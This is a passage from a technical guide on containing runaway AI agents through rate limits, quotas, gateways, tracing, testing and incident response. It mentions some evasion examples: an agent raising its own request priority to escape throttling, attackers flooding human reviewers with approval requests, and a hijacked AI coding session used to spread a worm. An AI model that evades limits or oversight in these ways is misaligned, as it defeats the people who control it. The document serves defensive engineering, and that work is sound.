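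A circuit breaker that affects multiple users should open only on errors that suggest the service is in trouble, such as a timeout or a message that the service is unavailable. An invalid value or a missing permission usually indicates a problem with the request, and an attacker can produce such errors at will.

Each service should also have its own breaker, as should each independent part of a service. Microsoft gives the example of a database divided into several sections, where a single breaker would block the healthy sections when one fails. When a breaker opens, the application can reduce the harm by returning stored data. An agent might still read yesterday's copy of a customer record, but it should not pay a refund based on that copy.

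A limit can lock people out without any attacker if its counter is wrong. *Failure Atlas* includes a fault that made LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, miscount the requests in progress for an API key. When a provider timed out or returned an error, the gateway sometimes failed to reduce the count. The count eventually reached its maximum, and the gateway rejected every request made with that key, even though none was running. Pandey and Singh recommend that such counts expire after a set time, or that the code reduce them however a request ends.

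Administrators need to be able to override a breaker when it is wrong. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* advises letting them force a breaker open or closed, and having applications log the calls that fail while it is open. The log shows who lost access and which work to repeat. Microsoft suggests that an application can store rejected requests and replay them after the service recovers. It should replay them slowly, since several thousand requests at once could overload the service again.

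## Setting quotas in the connected enterprise systems

A circuit breaker in a host counts only that host's calls. If 30 departments each run an agent on its own host, and each agent sends the customer system 100 requests per minute, the customer system receives 3,000 but each host counts only 100. The customer system also receives requests from scripts, other companies' agents and anyone with a stolen key. Only the customer system can count all these requests, so its quota is the last limit if the hosts' limits fail.

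Most vendors set quotas to protect their own platforms. *API Limits and Monitoring Your API Usage* (Westerman, 2024) explains that Salesforce limits requests because many customers share the same infrastructure. Such a quota stops one company's agents from slowing down another company's work, but an agent can still use up its own company's entire quota.

### How three vendors count requests

Microsoft Graph is the interface to Microsoft 365 services such as Outlook, Teams and the staff directory. Salesforce is best known for its customer database, and ServiceNow for its ticketing system.

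| | Microsoft Graph | Salesforce | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Requests or, in some services, units weighted by type of request | API calls, and slow requests in progress | Requests to one type of resource, such as incidents |
| Period | Mostly between a second and ten minutes | The preceding 24 hours | One hour |
| Who shares the limit | Varies by service: application, organisation, user or mailbox | The whole organisation | Nobody, since each user has a separate count |
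| Who sets it | Microsoft | Salesforce, by edition and number of licences | The customer's administrator |
| Reply to a refused call | Error 429, usually with a waiting time | Error 403 with the code REQUEST_LIMIT_EXCEEDED | Error 429 with a waiting time and the rule that applied |

Microsoft's *Throttling limits* lists dozens of limits, and the first one reached applies. Outlook allows 10,000 requests in ten minutes for each combination of application and mailbox, so an agent that loops in one mailbox can still work in the others. But the service for identity protection and conditional access accepts only one request per second from all of an organisation's applications together, so an agent that checks it every second uses the whole quota and leaves none for the security team's tools.

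ServiceNow leaves rate limits to its customers. An administrator can write a rule for one user, for a role or for everyone, and a rule for one user overrides the other two even if it is looser. According to ServiceNow's *Inbound REST API rate limiting*, a rule of 100 requests per hour for all users gives 100 to each of them, so fifty agents with their own accounts could send 5,000 an hour. A rule may take up to 30 seconds to take effect, during which an agent sending 50 requests per second could send 1,500.

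Administrators should be careful about changing a ServiceNow rate limit rule during an incident, and should export the list of violations first. ServiceNow's *Create an inbound REST API rate limit* warns that a new value resets the request count to zero and deletes the current hour's violations. If an agent has already made 500 requests and someone lowers its limit from 500 to 100, the agent can make another 100.

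The host relies on error messages to decide whether to wait or give up. A message that includes a waiting time gives it enough information to decide, but some Microsoft services, including OneNote, don't send one. Microsoft also counts the requests it refuses, so a host that retries immediately is refused for longer.

Salesforce's error is harder to interpret. Its number, 403, usually means that the caller lacks permission, so a host that checks only the number may tell the user to ask for access. Its code, REQUEST_LIMIT_EXCEEDED, is more specific, but Salesforce uses it both for an exhausted daily allocation, which can last until the next day, and for too many slow requests in progress, which may clear in seconds. The host can distinguish the two by keeping the organisation's usage figure, which Salesforce includes in its API responses.

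### How one agent can block payroll

In an example from Salesforce's quick reference to its limits, last updated in April 2025, an Enterprise Edition customer with 15 standard licences may make 115,000 API calls in 24 hours. This limit is 100,000 calls plus 1,000 for each licence, and all the customer's applications share it.

Suppose payroll, support and other tools use 30,000 calls per day, which leaves 85,000 for an agent that handles complaints. If Salesforce is the customer system in the constructed example, a normal run makes 50 calls, so the allocation covers 1,700 runs. A worst-case run makes 2,600 calls even without retries, and the 33rd such run would exhaust the allocation. An attacker can also exhaust it slowly, because one call per second looks harmless but adds up to 86,400 calls in a day.

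Westerman describes the daily limit of 115,000 API calls as soft, partly to allow for a runaway process. Salesforce continues to accept calls above that number while it is safe to do so. At some higher level, Salesforce blocks every API call from the organisation until the total for the preceding 24 hours falls back under the limit.

The rolling total can make the outage last much longer than the fault. Suppose 50 worst-case runs make 130,000 calls between 1 a.m. and 3 a.m., Salesforce then blocks the organisation, and someone stops the agent immediately. The 130,000 calls remain in the total until 1 a.m. the next day, so the payroll export fails that evening. The company can buy more calls, which may end the block sooner.

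If the agent and the payroll program share a service account, administrators can't tell from the user ID in the logs which program made the calls. The two may also have the same network address. Disabling the account would stop payroll as well as the agent.

### A separate identity for each agent

Westerman recommends giving each application a dedicated user and a registered identity, which Salesforce logs with every call. An administrator can then find the agent and disable it without disabling other applications. This doesn't protect the daily allocation, because Salesforce applies it to the organisation's total, not to each user. An agent with its own account can therefore still use up the allocation and block payroll.

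In ServiceNow, giving an agent its own account also gives it its own quota. If an agent and a support tool share an account limited to 100 requests per hour, the agent can use all 100 in the first minute, and the support tool has to wait for the next hour. With separate accounts, the agent can use up only its own quota.

Each identity creates work, since someone has to store its credentials, review its permissions and withdraw it when the agent is no longer used. More identities can also raise the total load. Microsoft's directory service gives each application its own allowance for reading an organisation's data but doesn't cap the total for all the organisation's applications. Ten agents with separate registrations can therefore use ten times as much as one. Estéfano, a ServiceNow employee, recommends spreading work over several accounts to increase throughput. That is sensible for a planned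 data transfer, but a company that wants to contain a cascade also needs a cap on the agents' combined traffic.

Some Microsoft services limit requests both for the whole organisation and for each application or user. Windows 365, which provides computers in the cloud, accepts 180 requests per minute from an organisation to list its machines. Microsoft announced that from 30 September 2025 it would lower the limit for a single application or user from 162 of these requests per minute to 90. The change was meant to stop any one of them from using up the organisation's quota, but two runaway agents could still do so together.

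### Reserving capacity for essential programs

Salesforce doesn't divide the daily allocation, so the company has to do it in a gateway that all its agents' calls pass through. It might allow the agents 60,000 calls in 24 hours, reserve 40,000 for payroll and support, and leave 15,000 as a margin.

The gateway has to count calls over the same period as Salesforce. If the gateway's counter resets at midnight, agents can make 60,000 calls shortly before midnight and 60,000 shortly after. That is 120,000 calls within 24 hours, more than the company's entire allocation, although the agents never exceeded their daily limit.

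Like separate connection pools, a fixed reservation leaves some capacity idle on quiet days. A more flexible rule would let agents use whatever is free and suspend them once the organisation's total passes 75,000 calls. The company could apply this rule using the usage figure in Salesforce's responses, which covers the whole organisation, including traffic that bypasses the gateway. Calls already in progress would still finish, so the threshold needs some margin.

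Microsoft's directory service lets a caller mark each request as low, normal or high priority. When the service has to refuse requests, it refuses low-priority ones first, but the label doesn't raise the limit. Microsoft recommends high priority only for requests that a user initiated. An agent's background work can run at low priority, but the host should set the label, because an agent that set its own could mark background requests as high priority to keep them from being refused first.

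### Limits weighted by cost

Counting requests gives a quick lookup the same weight as a search of the entire customer table. A Salesforce production system refuses new requests when 25 requests lasting 20 seconds or longer are running at once. Five customer searches that each make five slow requests would reach this limit if all the requests overlapped, using 0.02% of the daily allocation in the example.

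ServiceNow has a similar weakness. In an example configuration that Estéfano describes, 16 requests run at once, 150 more can wait, and the system refuses any beyond that. The 16 slots handle 80 requests per second if each takes 0.2 seconds, but only 1.6 per second if each takes ten seconds. An agent that sends five of these slow requests per second would fill the queue in under a minute, and everyone else would then get errors without having reached an hourly limit.

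Weighted limits count resource-intensive requests more heavily against the quota. In Microsoft's directory service, many requests use one unit, listing users uses two, and listing everyone in a group and its nested groups uses five. An organisation with under 50 users gets 3,500 units per application every ten seconds, enough for 3,500 one-unit requests or 700 of the group listings. Requesting only the necessary fields saves one unit, as does requesting fewer than 20 results, but every request uses at least one. Each response includes the number of units used, so the host can record how much of the quota each run used.

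These weights depend only on the type of request. Listing a group of ten people uses as many units as listing a group of 10,000, so the units only roughly measure the work involved. Weighting requests also makes it harder for developers to predict when a program will reach its limit.

Quotas based on measured load don't require an advance estimate of how much each type of request will consume. Microsoft's *Service protection API limits* describes two kinds of limit for the company's finance applications. One applies to each user over five minutes, and the other restricts requests whenever the whole system is under heavy load. The second kind can catch a resource-intensive query that nobody anticipated, but it may also refuse requests from people who did nothing unusual.

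Salesforce also caps how much work custom code can do inside its platform. An ordinary transaction can make up to 100 database queries, or 1,100 in total if it also runs code from certified partners. When one update triggers another, the chain can be at most 16 levels deep. An operator who draws the workflow as a graph can label the arrows with these limits, because Salesforce enforces them.

### New terms for agents

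In 2026, vendors began to publish rules specifically for agents. Salesforce's *Agent Integration Protocols*, dated 30 June 2026, are mandatory for outside agents that use its APIs. They prohibit agents from sharing credentials, bypassing rate limits or hiding the original caller behind a chain of other agents. They also direct agents to use interfaces made for them, such as MCP, where Salesforce offers these.

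With Salesforce's own MCP servers, however, an agent acts as the employee who authorised it. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* rules out service accounts there, so the logs name a responsible person and mark the call as MCP traffic. This makes calls easier to trace but doesn't give agents a separate allowance. Salesforce's *APIs from API Catalog*, which covers one way to build tools for these servers, says that calls through them are subject to the same rate limits as the employee's ordinary API calls.

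Some smaller vendors do count agents separately. Breakcold, which sells sales software, allows an organisation 600 requests per minute but a single agent identity only 180, according to its *MCP rate limits*. One runaway agent can therefore take at most 30% of the organisation's allowance. The whiteboard company Miro sets a daily allowance of MCP tool calls, from 100 on its free plan to 10,000 on its enterprise plan, according to its *MCP Usage and Daily Limits*. In the constructed example's worst case, a single request triggers 520 tool calls, which would exceed the daily allowance of 500 on Miro's second-cheapest plan.

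SAP, whose software runs many companies' finances and supply chains, went further in April 2026 and barred outside agents from calling its interfaces directly, according to *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. These agents have to go through SAP's own assistant, Joule, and SAP's integration gateway now charges by the call.

Charges like this extend denial of wallet to the connected systems. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reports that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, as a step toward charging for each use. Its *How Salesforce’s Claude ‘Tax’ Backfired With Customers* reports that some customers objected to paying both the model provider and Salesforce. Salesforce's August 2026 *Flex Credits Rate Card* lists operations on records as a type of usage but gives their price as "TBA".

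According to 虎嗅网, Salesforce charges about $0.10 per agent action. If each of the 520 tool calls counted as one action, a worst-case request would cost about $52, which would not appear on the model provider's bill. A company with such a contract needs a spending cap for the connected system as well as for the model.

### A gateway that counts across tools

When agents can reach one system through several tools, each with its own limit, a gateway between the agents and all their tools can add up the calls to that system. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends this in *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*. The controls it lists send all traffic through gateways for agents, models and MCP tools, limit its rate there, and raise an alert when spending or usage is abnormal.

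The gateway needs a list of which tools depend on which systems, and someone has to update that list when a tool changes. The gateway also adds a delay to every call. If it fails, the company has to choose between stopping all agents and letting them run without limits. It also can't count the work that a tool call triggers in other systems, such as the survey that starts when a ticket closes.

A gateway can recreate the shared-account problem if it logs in to Salesforce with one account for all agents. The Salesforce administrator then cannot tell the agents apart or block just one of them. Sharing an account may also breach Salesforce's rule against masking identities. The gateway should therefore forward each call using the calling agent's own credentials.

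### Following a run through several services

Separate credentials identify the agent that caused a problem but not the specific run. If an agent handles 200 complaints in separate runs and one run starts looping, an administrator can't tell which one it is from the credentials, because all the calls carry the same application identity. Without more information, the administrator can only stop the whole agent, which interrupts the 199 legitimate runs.

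The request identifier that lets agents share a turn counter can fill this gap if every later request includes it, even those made several services downstream. When the database slows down, its administrator can group the queries by identifier, find the run responsible and have the host stop it. The gateway can use the same identifier to count a run's calls across several agents and tools.

The identifiers that vendors already provide only partly help trace requests to a run. Salesforce gives every request an ID, but that ID links only the log entries for that request, not all the requests in the run. When Microsoft's directory service refuses a request, it identifies the application and the scope of the limit. ServiceNow lists violations by user. Salesforce also lets a caller send a client name, which can be any text and appears in the logs, so a host can put the run's identifier there.

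Services usually pass an identifier to each other in the `traceparent` header, defined by the World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard, and each service copies it into its own requests. MCP messages have a metadata field that can hold the same value. Agent2Agent, an open protocol for delegating work between agents, gives each task its own identifier. A long chain of delegation therefore has several identifiers, and the host still has to pass on the original one.

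In the complaint-handling example, the link can break in several places:

| Step | How the identifier can be lost | How the company can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool server calls the customer system | The server reads the MCP message but doesn't copy the metadata | Copy it into the client name or a header |
| A closed ticket starts a survey | The automation runs later, under its own account | Store the identifier in the ticket and have the automation read it |
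| An automatic email reply opens a new ticket | The reply arrives as an unrelated message | Match the reply to the old ticket and copy its identifier |
| The customer system queries its database | All queries use the same pool of connections | Add the identifier to each query as a comment |

The third row matters most for loops. If the new ticket keeps the original identifier, the host can count runs from one complaint and stop after the third run.

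Finding the run doesn't stop work that is already waiting in queues. Jarmak describes a related problem in which the system reassigns work from one agent to another, but the first agent isn't told and keeps working. The solution is to number each assignment and have the target system reject changes that carry an old number. A company can do something similar by keeping a list of cancelled runs and checking it in the gateway and in its own automations before each call. Salesforce won't check the company's list, so the check has to happen before the request is sent.

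Jarmak also gives separate identities to the work, each attempt at it and each outside effect. If a host restarts a failed run under a new identifier, its calls no longer count toward the same limit, and a run that fails repeatedly can consume far more than its share. The restart should keep the original request's identifier and add a new attempt number.

The host should assign the identifier, as with an idempotency key, rather than leave it to the model. A service should base a caller's quota on credentials it has verified. If the quota depended on the identifier alone, a caller could get a fresh allowance by inventing a new identifier.

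## Testing the limits and responding to a cascade

Request identifiers and limits are useful in an emergency only if every service passes on the identifiers and the host enforces the limits. The surest way to check both is to deliberately cause a cascade in a copy of the workflow where it can't do any harm.

### Preparing a safe copy

The test copy needs its own databases, queues, accounts and credentials, with no network route to the live systems. Outgoing email should go to a mailbox that only the testers read, or a looping agent could email real customers.

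The copy also needs a hard spending cap that nothing under test can change. One option is a separate account with the model provider that holds $50 of prepaid credit, with automatic refills switched off. The testers should first load $1 and confirm that calls stop when it runs out. A monthly cap that takes ten minutes to take effect is a poor substitute, because all of a test's spending may happen in that time.

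Most of the tests don't need a real model. The host's limits have to hold whatever the model outputs, so a script that answers every turn with another tool call tests them harder than a model would. It also costs nothing and behaves the same way every time. Pandey and Singh reproduced their retry storm this way, with 100 simulated agents and a mock provider that enforced a rate limit. The framework Srivastava and colleagues describe includes a "deterministic chaos harness", which injects faults repeatably.

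Testing whether legitimate tasks still finish requires a real model, because the result depends on how the model reacts to errors. These tests need many repetitions. After 20 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

### Six tests and their pass criteria

The tests below use the constructed example with these settings: 40 turns and $1 per request, five consecutive calls to one tool, and 150 database requests per run. Only the customer system retries, with three attempts per request, and its breaker opens after 20 failed attempts by one user.

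| Test | Set-up | What should act first | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Replay 200 past complaints | Nothing | Limits interrupt at most two runs |
| Slow service | Delay the database's answers to agents by 30 seconds | A ten-second deadline | No service starts work after the deadline, and staff lookups are as fast as usual |
| Failing service | Reject every database request for five minutes, then stop | The breaker | The run makes at most 25 attempts, and traffic returns to normal within a minute of recovery |
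| Permanently pending | Have a status tool always report unfinished work | The cap on calls to one tool | The agent makes five status calls, completes the original work and tells the user that confirmation is outstanding |
| Oversized results | Return 50,000 tokens per result instead of 1,000 | The budget | The host refuses the fifth turn |
| Many sessions | Start 100 runs at once, ten of which never finish by themselves | The limits on each run | Total spending stays under $33, and the other 90 runs finish |

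For each test, testers should record the number of calls at every service, the total cost, which limit was triggered first, how much the run had cost by then, and whether legitimate tasks finished. They should count calls in the services' own logs, because a host that miscounts calls will report the wrong total.

The test with a failing service has to include the recovery. A retry storm can keep a database overloaded after the original fault is gone, and a test that ends while the database is still down would miss this continued overload.

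The pending test catches a problem that reviews of individual tools mostly missed in *OverServe*. It also needs a second version in which the work finishes after a few minutes. If the host ends that run too, employees with a legitimate reason to wait won't receive their confirmation. In that case, the status tool should probably return a time for the agent's next check.

Testers can use oversized results to check whether the host reserves money before each call. At $3 per million input tokens, ignoring output costs, four turns cost $0.95 and a fifth would bring the total to $1.56. If the spending limit falls between those totals, a host that adds up costs only after each call will let the fifth turn through. The testers can then repeat the test with a cap on the length of each result to see whether the agent can finish its task from the shortened text.

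The test with many sessions should use at least as many as the company expects on its busiest day. Pandey and Singh found that their gateway preserved conversations almost perfectly with five sessions at once. With 100, it preserved only about 28% because sessions overwrote each other's history, yet every request still returned a success code.

This test can also show that a shared limit is too low. A normal run sends 50 database requests. If it takes two minutes, 100 simultaneous runs send 2,500 requests per minute, about twice the shared breaker's threshold of 1,200, and the breaker blocks legitimate requests. The host should therefore allow no more than 48 runs at a time and queue the rest.

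### Testing the limits behind the first one

When several limits cover the same loop, the one that acts first hides whether the others work. The testers can find out by switching the limits off one at a time. The table shows what should happen when a script requests the same customer search at every turn and all the services are healthy:

| Limits switched off | What should stop the run | Model calls | Database requests | Input cost |
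|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Five consecutive calls to one tool | 6 | 25 | $0.12 |
| Cap on calls to one tool | $1 budget | 22 | 110 | $0.96 |
| Budget as well | 150 database requests | 31 | 150 | $1.77 |
| Database limit as well | 40 turns | 40 | 200 | $2.82 |

If a run continues past the point where a limit should stop it, that limit is not being enforced. If the run stops earlier, an undocumented limit is active, such as a framework's default.

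A limit that works in the test copy may not apply in the live system, because a hosting service can override a limit set in the code. One simple check is to give a test account on the live system a limit of three turns and a harmless task that needs five. The company should repeat this check after every upgrade and rerun the full set of tests whenever it connects a new system.

### Signals that show a cascade early

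Three measurements can reveal a cascade while it is still small, and each has a blind spot.

The fastest way to detect padded results is to track how much the input grows each turn. In the constructed example, a normal turn adds about 1,000 tokens, so a result that adds 10,000 stands out by the next turn. Checking for fast growth won't catch repeated calls to a status tool that returns a few words at a time, because the input then grows more slowly than in normal work.

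The host can detect that loop by counting the calls since the agent last changed anything. The complaint-handling agent makes three calls before its first change, the email to the customer, so an alarm at eight calls would leave it some room. A research task may change nothing, so the host can instead check whether a call returns anything new, ignoring details such as timestamps, which differ every time.

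Calls per completed task can reveal waste across many runs, including loops that vary their calls. If agents complete 20 tasks an hour with 10 calls each, one looping run that makes 200 calls in that hour doubles the average from 10 to 20. In a company that completes 1,000 tasks an hour, the same loop raises the average only to 10.2, so the company also needs to watch the largest number of calls in any open run. If no tasks are finishing, the ratio is undefined, and the monitoring program should raise an alarm.

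The final answer is a poor signal of a cascade because it arrives only after the run has spent the money, and an endless run never produces one. A run may also complete its original task despite a cascade, as in the *OverServe* runs that made 200 calls.

Pandey and Singh call a failure "silent" if it returns a success code and passes the standard health checks. They argue that silent failures do more harm than loud ones because nothing prompts anyone to investigate. A cascade of successful calls fits this definition.

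Alarms only help if people have time to read them, and an attacker can use up that time. MITRE lists a technique in which adversaries flood an agent's reviewers with minor events or actions that need human approval. Combining all the alarms from one run into a single notice makes this flooding harder.

### Stopping the work

Responders should first save the logs and the list of active runs, because some emergency changes delete records, as a new ServiceNow rate limit does. They can then work through six steps:

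| Step | What to do | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new runs | Switch off every trigger, including schedules, incoming email and other programs, then suspend the runs in progress | The host's log shows no new model calls |
| 2. Revoke the agent's credentials | Cancel its keys, tokens and open sessions in every connected system | Each system rejects a test call that uses them |
| 3. Drain the queues | Pause the programs that process queued jobs and move the affected jobs to a holding queue | No affected job remains in a live or delayed queue |
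| 4. Find half-finished changes | Compare the host's record of intended actions with the records in each system | Every action has a known status |
| 5. Undo or complete them | Repair each change, starting with payments | A second comparison finds no mismatch |
| 6. Restart slowly | Admit a few runs at a time | Calls per completed task stay normal |

Stopping runs comes before revoking credentials because an agent that loses its access halfway through a run leaves more half-finished changes. It may also keep spending money on the model as it tries to get around the permission errors. If someone has stolen a key, revocation comes first, because the thief's calls don't pass through the company's host and only revocation stops them.

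Revoking one key may not be enough. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes an attacker who hijacked a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant. The attacker used the session to collect access tokens for GitHub, a code-hosting service, and spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories. In such a case, responders have to cancel the session and every token it could reach. They also need credentials separate from the agent's to make repairs.

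Connected systems may keep working even after the agent's run is stopped and its key is revoked. When an agent closes a ticket, the ticketing system accepts the request, queues a survey job and replies at once. A separate program later runs the job under its own account without contacting the agent, so stopping the agent or revoking its key has no effect on that program. If a runaway agent has left 12,000 jobs in the queue and the program handles ten per second, it will keep sending surveys for 20 minutes.

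Responders should move the affected jobs elsewhere instead of deleting the whole queue, which may also contain unrelated work such as payroll jobs. They can identify the affected jobs by the runaway run's request identifier. The moved jobs are also evidence of what the agent started. Responders should search separately for failed jobs, because many queues hold these back and retry them minutes or hours later.

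### Repairing half-finished changes

A stopped run can leave two systems in disagreement. For the complaint-handling agent, the host's log might show that it intended to pay a refund and close the ticket. The right repair depends on what the other systems show:

| Payment system | Ticket | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Paid once | Open | Close the ticket without paying again |
| Not paid | Closed | Pay, using the original idempotency key, or reopen the ticket |
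| Paid twice | Open or closed | Recover one payment and correct the ticket |
| Status unclear | Open or closed | Hold the case until the payment provider confirms what happened |

Completing a change is often safer than undoing it, because undoing it is a new change with its own effects. Reopening 3,000 tickets may trigger 3,000 emails unless someone first switches off the automation that sends them. If each ticket takes five backend requests, reopening them also sends 15,000 requests to systems that have only just recovered, so the repair program needs a rate limit too.

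Some changes can't be undone. If an agent has emailed a customer, for example, the company can only send a correction. Other changes are no longer safe to undo because an employee has since edited the same record, and restoring the old value would erase the employee's work. A repair program should therefore check that the record still contains what the agent wrote before restoring the old value. Restoring an entire database from a backup can erase employees' work across many records.

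### Restarting slowly

Before restarting, the company has to remove the cause and repeat the relevant test in the copy. It should also check whether the emergency left any limits in the wrong state. A spending cap may still be off, a rolling quota may still include yesterday's calls, and a gateway may still count requests that ended hours ago.

The work that accumulated during the outage can cause a second overload. If 300 complaints arrived while the agent was off, running them all at once would send 15,000 database requests. The host can start with one complaint, then run five at a time, and raise the number only after the queues behind the agent have emptied. If calls per completed task rise above the normal range, the host should go back to the previous number of complaints at a time.

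Frequent health checks can slow a system's recovery. Pandey and Singh describe a fault in the LiteLLM gateway in which each health check made a database query that blocked every other request until it finished. Such checks often run every ten seconds, and the resulting pauses caused timeouts throughout the application.

### Accidental loops and overspending

The clearest public case of an accidental cascade cost about $50,000. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article in the trade publication Help Net Security, describes the case based on Mandiant's report. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a vendor's blog post, gives more detail. A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record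 failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions.

These figures work out to about $3.30 per call and more than $800 per minute. A $5 budget with reservations would have blocked the second call. A provider's cap with a ten-minute delay would have allowed more than $8,000 in spending, and budget data updated every 8 to 12 hours would have arrived far too late.

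Two other companies overspent without an attacker, though a large bill alone doesn't show that an agent was looping. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing software company Maxio, told Fortune about an agent that wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*). A prepaid balance doesn't cap spending if it refills automatically, and according to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026), the agent's balance charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 whenever it reached zero.

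Amazon spent $1.8 million, or about $12,000 a day, on a coding project that used Claude, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). If that total came from many ordinary runs, a budget for the whole project would have caught the problem, but a limit on each run would not.

Broader counts are of little use for estimating how common cascades are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security vendor Cyera, found 344 verified cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of them involving no outside attacker, but this count combines runaway API spending with deleted databases, service outages and other harm.

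### Stolen credentials

Theft of model access has also cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which reports demand for language model credentials in underground markets. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) puts the fraudulent charges at more than $100,000 a day. At that rate, a company that takes 12 hours to notice the theft loses more than $50,000.

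These cases show how quickly a metered account can lose money, but they aren't evidence of deliberate cascades, because the thieves don't need to manipulate the victim's agent.

### Deliberate attacks and MITRE's rating

There is no confirmed public case of an attacker causing a cascade through a company's agent, judging by MITRE's rating. In the July 2026 release of *ATLAS*, MITRE still rates Agentic Resource Consumption "Feasible". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three grades:

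- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, which is a simulated attack by security testers, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

Denial of AI Service, the more general technique of overloading an AI system, has the higher rating of "Demonstrated". These ratings can change quickly because MITRE now updates *ATLAS* every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

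The lack of confirmed attacks may partly reflect how hard they are to recognise. An attacker who can edit a ledger could plant a corrupted value like the one at the financial-services company, and the bill and call log would look the same as after an accident. To tell an attack from an accident, investigators need the record the agent read just before its first repeated call, and that record's edit history to see who last changed it.
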